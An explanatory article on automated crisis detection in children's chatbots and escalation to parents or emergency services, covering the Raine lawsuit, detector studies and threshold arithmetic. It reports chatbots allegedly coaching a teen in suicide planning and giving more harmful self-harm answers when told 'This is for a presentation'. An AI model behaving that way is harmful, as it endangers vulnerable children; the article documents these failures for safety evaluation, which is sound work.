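# Automated crisis detection in children's AI conversations and escalation to parents or emergency services

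## What crisis escalation is and how it reached children's chatbots

Crisis escalation means referring a conversation to a person who can help when someone in it seems to be in danger. In AI products that children use, software first scans what a child types for signs of suicide, self-harm or abuse and flags anything that looks worrying. The company then has to decide whether to alert a member of its staff, a parent, a child-protection agency or the emergency services.

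Social networks and schools had spent years scanning young people's writing for signs of crisis before chatbot companies began alerting parents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started sending alerts in September 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did the same for its own chatbot in July 2026.

A *flag* is an automated mark on a message or conversation that may show a crisis. An *escalation* is any step that takes a flagged conversation beyond the chat. When a chatbot gives a despairing teenager a hotline number, it makes a *crisis referral*, which is not an escalation because nobody outside the chat has been told anything. Much of the dispute over ChatGPT's part in one boy's death is about the difference between referral and escalation.

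### One conversation, start to finish

Maya, an invented fifteen-year-old, uses a chatbot for chemistry homework. Her account is linked to her mother's, which they both agreed to. One evening she stops asking about chemistry and writes that everyone would be better off without her.

A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scans the message and scores how likely it is to concern self-harm. Maya hasn't mentioned an act or a plan, but her message is still suicidal ideation, a term that covers everything from a passive wish not to be here to a plan with intent. Her message is at the vague end of that range, and its score is middling. If the score passes a threshold the company chose beforehand, the software flags the message, but Maya sees neither the score nor the flag.

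She does see the reply, which acknowledges what she wrote and makes a crisis referral by giving a hotline number and suggesting that she talk to an adult she trusts. She answers that she is fine, then twenty minutes later types that she has picked a day.

The score now jumps, and the conversation goes into a queue for human review. The reviewer has to work out whether Maya is describing herself, drafting a short story or quoting a song, probably without being able to ask her. This reviewer decides that she means it and sends a parent alert. Her mother gets a message on her phone that Maya's conversation suggested a serious risk, with advice on how to bring it up.

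Suppose Maya's mother is on a night shift and doesn't look at her phone, and Maya's last message suggests she plans to act today. The reviewer may judge the risk imminent, meaning a danger to life close enough to justify contacting the emergency services, and police or other responders may go to the house for a welfare check. When OpenAI launched its alerts, it wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it was still working out when to contact law enforcement, and gave the example of an imminent threat to life when no parent can be reached.

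Small changes to the story can interrupt the escalation. Without a linked account, the system has no parent to alert. If Maya had stopped typing after "fine", a reviewer might never have seen the conversation.

### The ladder of responses

The possible responses form a ladder, from one that the child never notices to one that brings strangers to the door.

| Response | What happens | Who learns of it |
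|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | Software marks the message and the chat carries on | Nobody |
| Changed reply | A more careful model answers, or the chatbot refuses a request or ends the chat | The child |
| Crisis referral | The reply points to a hotline, a professional or another source of help | The child |
| Human review | A person reads the flagged material and decides whether to go further | A stranger at the company or its contractor |
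| Parent alert | The company tells a parent that there may be a serious risk | The parent |
| Report to an authority | The company or a school reports suspected abuse | A child-protection agency or the police |
| Emergency contact | The company asks for a welfare check | Responders, and usually the household |

The responses are ordered by how widely they share the child's private words. This order is only a rough guide to how much harm a mistaken response does, because a parent alert may be worse than a police visit for a child who is in danger at home. A company also doesn't have to take the steps one at a time. A message that describes a suicide attempt in progress can justify several at once.

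One version of the second rung is fairly uncontroversial. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would pass conversations that show acute distress to its reasoning models, which spend longer working through the context before they answer. Ending the chat is more contested, because it stops the software from saying anything harmful but also leaves a child alone just when she has chosen to speak. Meta (2026) asked more than 75 mental health clinicians to assess its chatbot's answers to teenagers, and one improvement it drew from their feedback was that the chatbot should not end such conversations too abruptly.

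### The vocabulary of error

Any such system makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a flag or an alert where there was no crisis, such as when a parent gets a frightening message about a short story. A false negative is a crisis that the system does not flag or escalate.

Four rates describe how often these happen. Suppose a product scans 100,000 conversations, and 100 of them involve a real crisis. The base rate, the share of scanned conversations that involve a real crisis, is one in a thousand. The software flags 90 of the 100, so its sensitivity, the share of real crises it catches, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of harmless conversations it does not flag, is 99%. It wrongly flags the other 1% of the 99,900 harmless conversations, which adds 999 false flags to the 90 real ones. Its precision, the share of all 1,089 flags that concern a real crisis, is about 8%.

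A vendor could correctly advertise that system as 99% specific even if the person reading its flags found nothing wrong in eleven out of twelve. This happens when the base rate is low, meaning few of the conversations screened involve a real crisis, and it is why "accuracy" on its own means so little in this field.

### Which products do this

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Meta AI now have the most visible crisis detection systems. Companion apps, in which a chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, are similar but more intimate in tone. The best known is Character.AI, which critics have blamed for more than one teenager's suicide and which introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. Mental health apps for teenagers are a smaller group. Their users come to talk about distress, so real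 crises should be far more common there than in a homework helper.

Social platforms and schools were using detection systems before chatbot companies were. The platforms scan posts and searches. Schools buy software from companies such as Gaggle to scan what pupils write in their school accounts and pass worrying passages to school staff, though how well this has worked is disputed. A chatbot company may have only an email address and a guess at the user's age, whereas a school has a counsellor who knows the child.

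These categories have begun to overlap. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports on a North Carolina couple who allege that Google's chatbot Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, drew their 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide. Gemini is a general chatbot, but this was a school device, and it is not obvious which adult was supposed to be monitoring her use of it.

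Chatbots also removed a safeguard that older systems had, which was that other people could see the warning signs. A friend who sees a worrying post on a social network can ring the child or report it. Meta's process for Facebook and Instagram starts when the company becomes aware of such a post, and it led to more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025. A conversation with a chatbot has no other readers, so if the company's software misses the danger, or detects it but alerts no one, only the child knows.

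### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. On 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They argued that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations and could "flag messages for human review", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, published that day.

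In their *First Amended Complaint*, which presents only their side of the lawsuit, Adam's parents, the Raines, allege that OpenAI's moderation software ran during every conversation he had. The software scores text and images for self-harm, violence and other categories, and they say it flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. According to the complaint, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025, and ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16. The parents say OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. They also say the company already automatically refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics, but chose not to use its ability to intervene when the subject was suicide.

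If these numbers are accurate, the detector's threshold was not set too high. More than half of the flagged messages, 196 of the 377, scored 50% or less, so the software was flagging messages on fairly weak evidence. Even if a person had reviewed only messages that scored above 90%, Adam's conversations would have reached a human reviewer as many as 23 times.

According to Adam's parents, detection also failed. The last image he uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk, which would be a false negative. A reviewer who knew about the previous months would probably have recognized the risk without the score.

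OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and said that a full reading of the chat history shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. According to the filing, ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. He had told it that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that people around him had ignored him when he reached out. NBC News (2025), in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, reported that OpenAI blamed his misuse of the product, including his attempts to get around its safeguards, and other people's failure to respond to obvious signs of distress. The company also invoked Section 230, the US law that largely shields platforms from liability for content on them, though how it applies to AI is unsettled. The family's lawyer,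 Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". Neither news report mentions any response from the company to the 377 flags.

The two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests, since there could have been both more than 100 crisis referrals and 377 flags in the same seven months. ChatGPT detected the subject often enough to direct Adam to help repeatedly, but if his parents are right, nothing in OpenAI's process passed that information to a person who could act on it. Detecting a crisis and escalating it are separate decisions. A company can build an excellent detector and decide that nobody will act on its output, or never decide what to do with it. The flag counts can't show whether escalation would have saved Adam.

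Outsiders can see only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company had filed the transcripts under seal. OpenAI added in December that the family wanted to keep only selected parts of them sealed. A California court's coordination order, *Order Re* (2026), lists the Raine suit among a growing group of ChatGPT cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced more suits in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their main charge as unfounded claims of safety, especially in what the company told parents.

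### From lawsuit to parent alert

On 2 September 2025, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised that within a month parents would be able to receive notifications when its system detected a teenager in "acute distress". Axios reported that the company was then directing suicidal users to hotlines and, citing privacy, not referring self-harm cases to the police. The alerts went live on 29 September, with a small team of trained reviewers checking what the software flagged before parents were notified. OpenAI says it had started work on its family controls earlier that year, so the lawsuit may have sped them up but not caused them.

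Meta's first step, announced on 26 February 2026, was to alert parents enrolled in Instagram's supervision programme if their children repeatedly searched for terms clearly associated with suicide or self-harm. Meta was then on trial in two states over harms to children. Ortutay (2026), in *As Meta battles addiction claims in court*, quoted Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, who thought the trials explained the timing and objected that children deserve protection whether or not their parents sign up. His objection still applies, because every parent alert since has also required parents to sign up.

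Meta then launched alerts about conversations with Meta AI on 16 July 2026, according to *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (Najib and Dunn, 2026). The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and again went only to supervising parents. Meta said at the same time that it was building a way to contact emergency services about conversations with its chatbot, for adults as well as teenagers. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI had also announced a planned feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to receive similar notifications.

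OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users there if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. It also added parent alerts about eating disorders. The automatic placement partly meets Golin's objection, since teenagers now get the stricter model behaviour without a parent doing anything. The alerts still go only to parents with a linked account.

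## Deciding what to flag and detecting it

The companies that alert parents use a sentence or two to describe what their software looks for. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* gives the example of a teenager making a clear reference to hurting themselves, even a subtle one. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* mentions serious self-harm concerns and acts of violence, though parents hear about violence only if OpenAI bans the account over it. Neither description explains how to distinguish a passing wish not to be here from a serious concern. Each company must have made that distinction, because training or testing a detector requires examples of what it should flag and what it should leave alone.

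### What counts as a crisis

Suicidal ideation covers several states of mind. A child with passive ideation wishes not to be alive but isn't thinking of doing anything about it. A child with active ideation thinks about killing herself. She has a plan if she has settled on a time, place or method, and intent if she means to act. She can have either without the other. For example, she may be set on dying tonight but have planned nothing. Maya, the fictional fifteen-year-old, went from passive ideation to the beginnings of a plan in twenty minutes.

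Self-injury without suicidal intent needs its own category. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025), which adapted its definitions from World Health Organization guidance, separates it from suicidal ideation by whether the speaker wants to die. Young people often hurt themselves to cope with distress, so an alert that mentions suicide could be wrong and frighten parents. A company still can't ignore self-injury, because it raises the risk of a later suicide attempt.

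Some crises involve no mention of death. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter from the health technology company Verily that covers suicide, self-harm, abuse, neglect, disordered eating, psychosis, substance misuse and violence towards others. Disordered eating is hard to spot because a question about skipping lunch can look like any other question about dieting. With abuse, the danger comes from another person, possibly the parent who would get the alert.

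A child may also be worried about a friend. In that case, the person in danger isn't the account holder, and the company probably doesn't know who it is. Some children will say "a friend" when they mean themselves.

Policies can easily leave out when a crisis happened. A teenager writing about her recovery from a suicide attempt two years ago is not in the same danger as one who attempted suicide last night. For *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), clinicians labeled seven types of crisis, including child abuse, and recorded when each one happened.

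### Grading severity

The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use when they interview patients, grades suicidal ideation in five steps: a wish to be dead, general thoughts of suicide, thoughts that include a method, some intent to act, and a specific plan with the intent to carry it out. It records suicidal behaviour separately, including preparations and attempts.

In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) used the scale to define four grades for written posts and tied each grade to what a clinician would do. The last column below is one way to translate those responses into steps a chatbot company could take.

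| Grade | What the writing shows | What a clinician would do | What a chatbot company could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Suicide comes up, but nothing suggests that the writer is at risk | Make sure help is available | Offer a crisis referral and, if a friend is in danger, help the child tell an adult |
| Ideation | Hopelessness, feeling like a burden or a wish not to exist, without a plan | Talk directly, plan for safety together and follow up | Make a crisis referral, and send the conversation to a human reviewer if the signs persist |
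| Behaviour | Thoughts of a specific method, access to means or growing urgency | Assess promptly, limit access to means and consider more intensive care | Review quickly and usually alert a parent |
| Attempt | A past or current attempt, a goodbye or an immediate plan | Treat it as a psychiatric emergency | Review at once, alert a parent and consider contacting emergency services |

A company would have to adapt these grades before using them. Krishnan and colleagues put a worried question about somebody else in the lowest grade because the writer isn't at risk. That makes sense for a clinic but could leave a child to deal with a friend's secret alone. They also put past attempts in the top grade, whereas the detector in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) is designed to discard reflections on past events if there is no sign of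 current risk. The same message about a past attempt could therefore be treated as an emergency in one system and a false positive in the other. The company has to decide in its written policy how to handle such messages, ideally based on how long ago the attempt was and how the child is now.

The boundary between ideation and behaviour is probably the most important one for parents, and Krishnan and colleagues found that it was the hardest for every automated method they tested. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of earlier studies, similarly found that chatbots agreed with clinicians at the extremes of risk but failed at intermediate levels.

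Clinicians also find intermediate levels of risk hard to judge. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), four counsellors scored 100 real transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis chat service for young people. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.91 on whether a case was low risk, 0.67 for moderate risk, 0.63 for high risk and 0.76 for very high risk. If experts who specialize in suicidal young people disagree this much, the decision to tell a parent about a conversation shouldn't rest solely on a detector's exact risk rating.

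### Detectors that read one message

The oldest detector, and the cheapest to run, is a list of words and phrases. Anyone can inspect the list to see why it flagged a message. But it flags "this homework is killing me" and misses Maya's message that everyone would be better off without her. Lists work better for searches, which are short and often literal. Meta's Instagram alerts also require repeated searches, which filters out some searches made out of idle curiosity.

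A trained classifier instead learns from thousands of messages that people have labeled. Software turns each message into numbers that represent its wording and meaning, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. It can then score a new message in a fraction of a second. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* describes a classifier for young people's crisis texts that used self-reference, negation, low self-worth and absolutist expressions. Such a classifier has some chance of flagging Maya's first message, which contains no obvious keyword.

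A classifier can only detect the types of crisis its labels cover. Nelson and colleagues compared Verily's filter, a language model that judges one message at a time, with general moderation tools from OpenAI and NVIDIA. They used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of which indicated a crisis, and two clinicians labelled them and almost always agreed. Verily's filter caught 99.0% of the crises, with a specificity of 99.2%. OpenAI's tool caught only 41.9%, with a specificity of 99.9%, but it caught 88.2% on 794 human-written messages from a dataset about suicide and self-harm. It probably did worse on the first test partly because that test included several types of crisis it doesn't cover.

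Verily's own figures also make its filter look better than it is. The harmless messages in the first test concerned topics such as appointments, insurance and lab results, and 91% of the crisis messages were explicit. A suicidal statement is much easier to tell from an insurance query than from a song lyric. On the human-written messages, the filter's specificity fell to 85.9%, so it wrongly flagged about one harmless message in seven.

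These tools are worse at judging severity. Krishnan and colleagues collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and a psychiatrist assigned each post one of four severity grades. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into a number from 0 to 1, where higher is better. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.86 at separating the two higher grades from the two lower ones. Its F1 averaged over all four grades was 0.395, because it put too many posts in the most severe grade. A company that alerted parents whenever the tool assigned that grade would alert far too many parents.

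### Language models that judge a conversation

A company can also give a language model a written policy and ask whether a conversation meets it. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) includes a working prompt that defines each crisis category, gives examples, and has the model pick the one category that best fits the whole conversation and briefly explain its choice. The company can change what this detector looks for by editing the policy, whereas a trained classifier would need newly labelled messages. The explanation also gives a human reviewer a starting point. Allowing only one category is a mistake for children, though. If a child feels suicidal because of abuse at home, the detector could label the conversation as suicide risk and omit the abuse, and an alert might then go to the abuser.

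The wording of the policy makes a large difference. When Krishnan and colleagues gave language models a policy written by a psychiatrist, with clinical definitions of each grade, the average F1 rose from 0.395 to 0.562. The same psychiatrist graded the posts, so some of the gain may reflect his own way of distinguishing the grades. Asking the models to reason step by step made them worse on long, messy Reddit posts and better on short statements written by clinicians. It could help or hurt on teenagers' chats, so a company has to test it on its own conversations.

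The choice of model also affects how much gets flagged. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three models on 3,000 items. They largely agreed on whether a crisis was present (alpha = 0.80), but Claude flagged 16.2% of the items, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. Switching from GPT-5 to Claude would have given human reviewers about 50% more flags under the same policy.

Reading whole conversations takes more computation than reading single messages. If a child sends 100 messages of 50 words each, a model that reads them once, at the end, processes 5,000 words. A model that rereads all of them after each new message processes 50 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 252,500 words. Storing the results of earlier readings can avoid much of this extra computation, but the difference explains why companies are tempted to check less often.

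Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested the cheaper arrangement in Sona, a mental health chatbot for adults. A language model read each complete transcript after the conversation ended. On separate dialogues labelled by four clinical experts, it caught all 58 cases of ongoing active suicidal ideation and wrongly flagged only 2 of 309 harmless ones. These results are excellent, but the harmless group excluded every dialogue with an ambiguous warning sign, and a detector for teenagers would struggle with those. Waiting for the conversation to end also delays detection, so Maya could have named a day and kept typing for another hour before the detector read anything.

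Areias and colleagues use a small classifier to read each new message along with everything before it, and run a slower reasoning model only when the classifier finds possible risk. The reasoning model checks whether the user was using a metaphor, exaggerating or describing the past. Five psychologists labelled 662 simulated conversations, and the researchers tested the detector on 400 of them, in which the users were simulated adults rather than children. After both checks, the detector caught 92% of the risky conversations but also flagged 15% of the safe ones.

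In a two-step detector, the second step can only confirm what the first has caught. If each step catches 95% of the real crises that reach it, together they catch about 90%. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, show how much a first classifier can miss in real use. They audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot that some of them work on. A language model searched the conversations for suicide risk and self-injury, and clinicians read the ones it flagged that Ash's safety classifier had not. The classifier had detected 456 of the conversations the model flagged, and clinicians confirmed 80 more that it had missed. Even if all 456 were real, the classifier caught only about 85% of the known cases.

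Ash gave crisis resources in 77 of those 80 conversations, so Stamatis and colleagues could fairly report that the product as a whole rarely failed. The result would look much worse for a system that alerts parents, because the child would have got a hotline number but nobody else would have known. Adam Raine's parents say this is what happened to him. One easy improvement is to flag every conversation in which the chatbot makes a crisis referral, though this could create a lot of extra work if it hands out hotline numbers freely.

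The audit also included a random sample of 600 conversations. Clinicians found six with real suicide risk or self-injury, and the language model had flagged all six. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

### Risk that builds up slowly

A teenager may give away a favourite possession, stop seeing friends and then seem oddly calm. None of these signs would look alarming in a single message. Glasner and colleagues instructed Sona to ask directly about safety when such signs appeared together. Unlike a scanner for social media posts, a chatbot can clear up some ambiguous messages by asking, although Maya's "fine" shows that the answer may not be true.

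For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media worked with psychiatrists from Stanford to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where the companies offered them. They found that the chatbots handled explicit statements fairly well but missed "breadcrumbs", or clues spread over longer conversations. The chatbots turned to side issues or offered medical explanations for signs of a psychiatric emergency.

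Companies have since replaced those models, but the weakness remains. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, based on scenarios by clinicians. Telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager, and how to keep teenagers safe, cut their overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. But when the suicide risk was indirect, they failed 52% of the time with or without these instructions.

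Some of the chatbots' saved reasoning helps explain this. In the opening messages, the chatbots treated a warning sign as a safety concern 69% of the time, mentioned it without connecting it to any risk 30% of the time, and left it out 1% of the time. So a detector that reads more of the conversation won't necessarily do better, because when these models missed a risk, they had usually mentioned the relevant detail without recognizing what it meant. Mock and colleagues graded chatbots' replies rather than separate detectors, and a language model did most of the grading, but a company that uses similar models to judge conversations should expect a similar problem.

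Long conversations also make explicit statements harder for models to detect. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some of them suicidal, up to 200 turns into therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. They asked 49 language models and eight clinicians to identify the suicidal ones. Every family of models got worse as the conversations grew longer, while the clinicians' F1 score stayed at 0.86. But the best models started with higher scores, and eight of nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns.

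The content of the conversation before the statement mattered more than its length alone, and conversations designed to mislead the models reduced performance the most. Repeating the detection instructions is a simple partial remedy. When Kalinich and colleagues did this, the leading models typically recovered 89% of their lost performance on therapy transcripts, but only 38% in the deliberately misleading conversations.

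A detector may catch a risky conversation late. Areias and colleagues' system caught 92% of risky conversations but only 57% of risky turns. A conversation counted as caught if the system flagged any risky turn in it. In about a fifth of risky conversations, the system first raised a flag at least two turns after the psychologists had. The psychologists also differed on timing, and when more than one of them saw risk in a conversation, they agreed on the exact turn where it began only 61% of the time. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, likewise reports that clinicians' safety labels for individual turns are unreliable. It therefore makes more sense to judge a detector by whether it flags a conversation in time for someone to help than by whether it flags the right turn.

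Some risk builds up over weeks. *It is the journey not the destination* argues that people can deteriorate through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from others without any single exchange looking unsafe. To catch this, a company can keep a running score for each account. A simple version adds each day's highest message score, *x*, to a fraction of the previous total:

*R*(today) = *x*(today) + 0.8 × *R*(yesterday)

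Suppose the cut-off is 1. A child who quotes one bleak lyric that scores 0.9 stays below it, and a week later that score has decayed to about 0.19. Another child whose messages score just 0.3 every day passes the cut-off on the fifth day. A detector that looked for a single message above 0.9 would never flag the second child.

A running risk score for each account needs little computing, but it requires the company to keep a record of a child's worst moments. It can also cause a teenager who writes horror stories to be flagged repeatedly. Glasner and colleagues gave their model summaries of earlier conversations as background but did not let them trigger an alert without new evidence. This prevents people from being flagged indefinitely for something they once said, but it would be too cautious for an account like Adam Raine's, where, according to his parents, flags became far more frequent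 over several months. A reasonable compromise is to let a rising score move an account up the queue for human review but require recent evidence before anyone alerts a parent. Most studies of chatbot detectors have looked only at single conversations, so there is little evidence on how well this works.

Conversation history can also help a detector interpret private language. One Ash user had explained a code in which shapes, symbols and colours stood for self-harm, suicidal thoughts and how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier didn't flag it. No keyword list would have caught it either, but a detector with access to the earlier explanation might have.

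### Teenagers' own language

Much of this evidence comes from adults or from software imitating people, because real teenagers' conversations with chatbots are hard for researchers to get. For *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 344 chatbot conversations from 15 young people, 11 of whom were aged 13 to 17. They split the conversations into 3,999 short exchanges, labelled them for risk and added synthetic examples. General moderation tools had F1 scores between 0.09 and 0.73, with OpenAI's the lowest, while a model the researchers trained on this kind of data scored 0.88.

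For crisis detection, the gap is smaller than it looks, because Yu and colleagues also counted risks such as bias, loss of privacy and inappropriate chatbot behaviour, which a self-harm detector does not need to flag. The teenagers took part with their parents' consent and chose which conversations to share, so the most desperate conversations are probably missing.

The krisenchat transcripts are closer to a real crisis, since they came from girls and young women aged 14 to 25 who were asking for help. Thomas and colleagues tested whether a language model could match the counsellors' risk grades. At best, it identified only 31% of the very-high-risk cases, though it may have placed some of the others just one grade too low. The model, Mixtral-8x7B, is small and badly out of date. It also read only a few retrieved passages at a time, while the chat histories often ran to hundreds of messages.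 A newer model would probably do much better, but it could still miss a crucial sentence if the wrong passages were retrieved.

Slang changes faster than anyone can relabel data. Young people write "unalive" to get around filters, use emojis in place of words and say "I'm dead" when something is funny. Only 8.6% of the crisis messages in Verily's test contained slang or disguised language, so the filter's high overall sensitivity is weak evidence that it detects such messages. A company can sample recent conversations and ask young people what new expressions mean, but it will always be somewhat behind.

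Song lyrics, fiction and schoolwork are difficult in a different way, because the harmless and worrying explanations can both be true. A pupil writing about Ophelia needs to discuss suicide, and a pupil who keeps returning to the same despairing lyric may have chosen it because it describes how she feels. Software can recognize a famous lyric and lower the risk score, but it shouldn't lower it to zero. Claims about homework need similar caution. Stamatis and colleagues repeated a test that adds "This is for a presentation" to dangerous questions. Harmful answers about suicide and self-harm rose from 0.4% to 10.0% for Ash and from 12.7% to 58.1% for Kimi K2, a general model, although they fell for GPT-5.2. The test measured answers rather than flags, but a language model that gives more harmful answers because of this sentence might also miss more conversations that it should flag.

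Less is known about detection in languages other than English. The tests of Verily's filter, the Reddit posts and the trial of Sona were all in English. *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?* cites research in which language models did worse than trained classifiers at detecting suicide risk in Chinese social media posts, and a study in which counselling performance differed between Chinese and English. Translating an English test set isn't enough to find such gaps, because jokes and euphemisms rarely translate well and many teenagers mix languages in one sentence. Meta plans to offer its alerts to supervising parents worldwide by the end of 2026, so it will need to have native speakers label real examples in each language and to measure sensitivity separately for each.

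## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed cases

A lower threshold catches more children in crisis, but it also flags more who are fine. The company has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more crisis.

### One million teenagers

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) put that at about 1.2 million people. The estimate covers all ages. Assuming it also holds for teenagers, a chatbot with one million teenage users a week would have 1,500 who show these signs and 998,500 who don't.

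Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

True flags: 0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350

False flags: 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985

Precision: 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) = 12%

About seven out of eight flags are wrong, and the detector still misses 150 teenagers in crisis. A specificity of 99.9% would reduce false flags to about 999 and raise precision to 57%. A vendor that rounds specificity to the nearest whole percent therefore omits a digit that strongly affects precision.

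Human review can help about as much. If reviewers read all 11,335 conversations flagged by the 99% detector and pass on 95% of the real crises and 10% of the false flags, precision rises to 56%. But the reviewers dismiss about 68 teenagers who were in crisis, so the sensitivity of the whole system falls to 85.5%.

| System | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
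| 99% specificity, no review | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% specificity, no review | 1,350 | 150 | about 999 | 57% |
| 99% specificity, then review | about 1,282 | about 218 | about 999 | 56% |

If every teenager had a linked account, about a thousand families a week would get a false alert, even with review. If these alerts were spread at random, about 5% of the families with nothing to worry about would get at least one in a year. But they would probably cluster on teenagers who write horror stories or joke about death, so most families would never get one and a few would get several.

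These rates describe one teenager's use over a week, whereas published tests usually measure single messages or conversations. Suppose a detector has a specificity of 99.9% per message and a teenager who is not in crisis sends 100 messages a week. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag that week is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a specificity of about 99.99% per message.

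Precision also depends on the base rate, and 0.15% could be wrong for teenagers. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved. OpenAI also counted only explicit signs of planning or intent, so Maya's first message would not have qualified. *Predicting Lifetime Suicide Attempts in a Community Sample of Adolescents* cites a study of 13,325 primary care patients in Pennsylvania, aged 14 to 24, in which 0.3% had attempted suicide in the previous week. Patients at a clinic aren't typical chatbot users, but if 0.3% of the million teenagers were in crisis, the first detector's precision would be 21%. In a mental health app where one user in a hundred was in crisis, its precision would be 48%.

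Laboratory tests often hide this problem. Verily's filter had a precision of about 99% in its main test because half of the messages indicated a crisis. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision among the million teenagers would be about 16%. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar warning about studies in which half the people are cases.

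The table also makes the 99.9% detector look easier to build than it is, because it leaves sensitivity at 90%. Raising the threshold on an existing detector reduces false flags but also misses more real crises. Two studies of mental health patients suggest how many, although their models predicted suicide attempts from health records, not conversations. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the top 5% of risk scores accounted for 43% of the attempts in the next 90 days, and 5.4% of the patients in that group made an attempt. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, which used the top 1%, precision was about twice as high, at 11%, but the model caught only 18% of attempts.

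OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that the company was tuning the thresholds. Tuning thresholds can make a detector flag more content, but it can't make the detector better at distinguishing a crisis from a song lyric. To reduce both false alarms and missed cases, a company needs a better detector or more information about the child.

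### When an alert is worth sending

A precision of 12% sounds terrible, but whether it is acceptable depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a conversation involves a real crisis, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed crisis. If the company sends an alert, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. An alert is the better choice when

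(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed crisis is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should alert a parent whenever the probability of a crisis is above 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, even if the child is probably fine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, with the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

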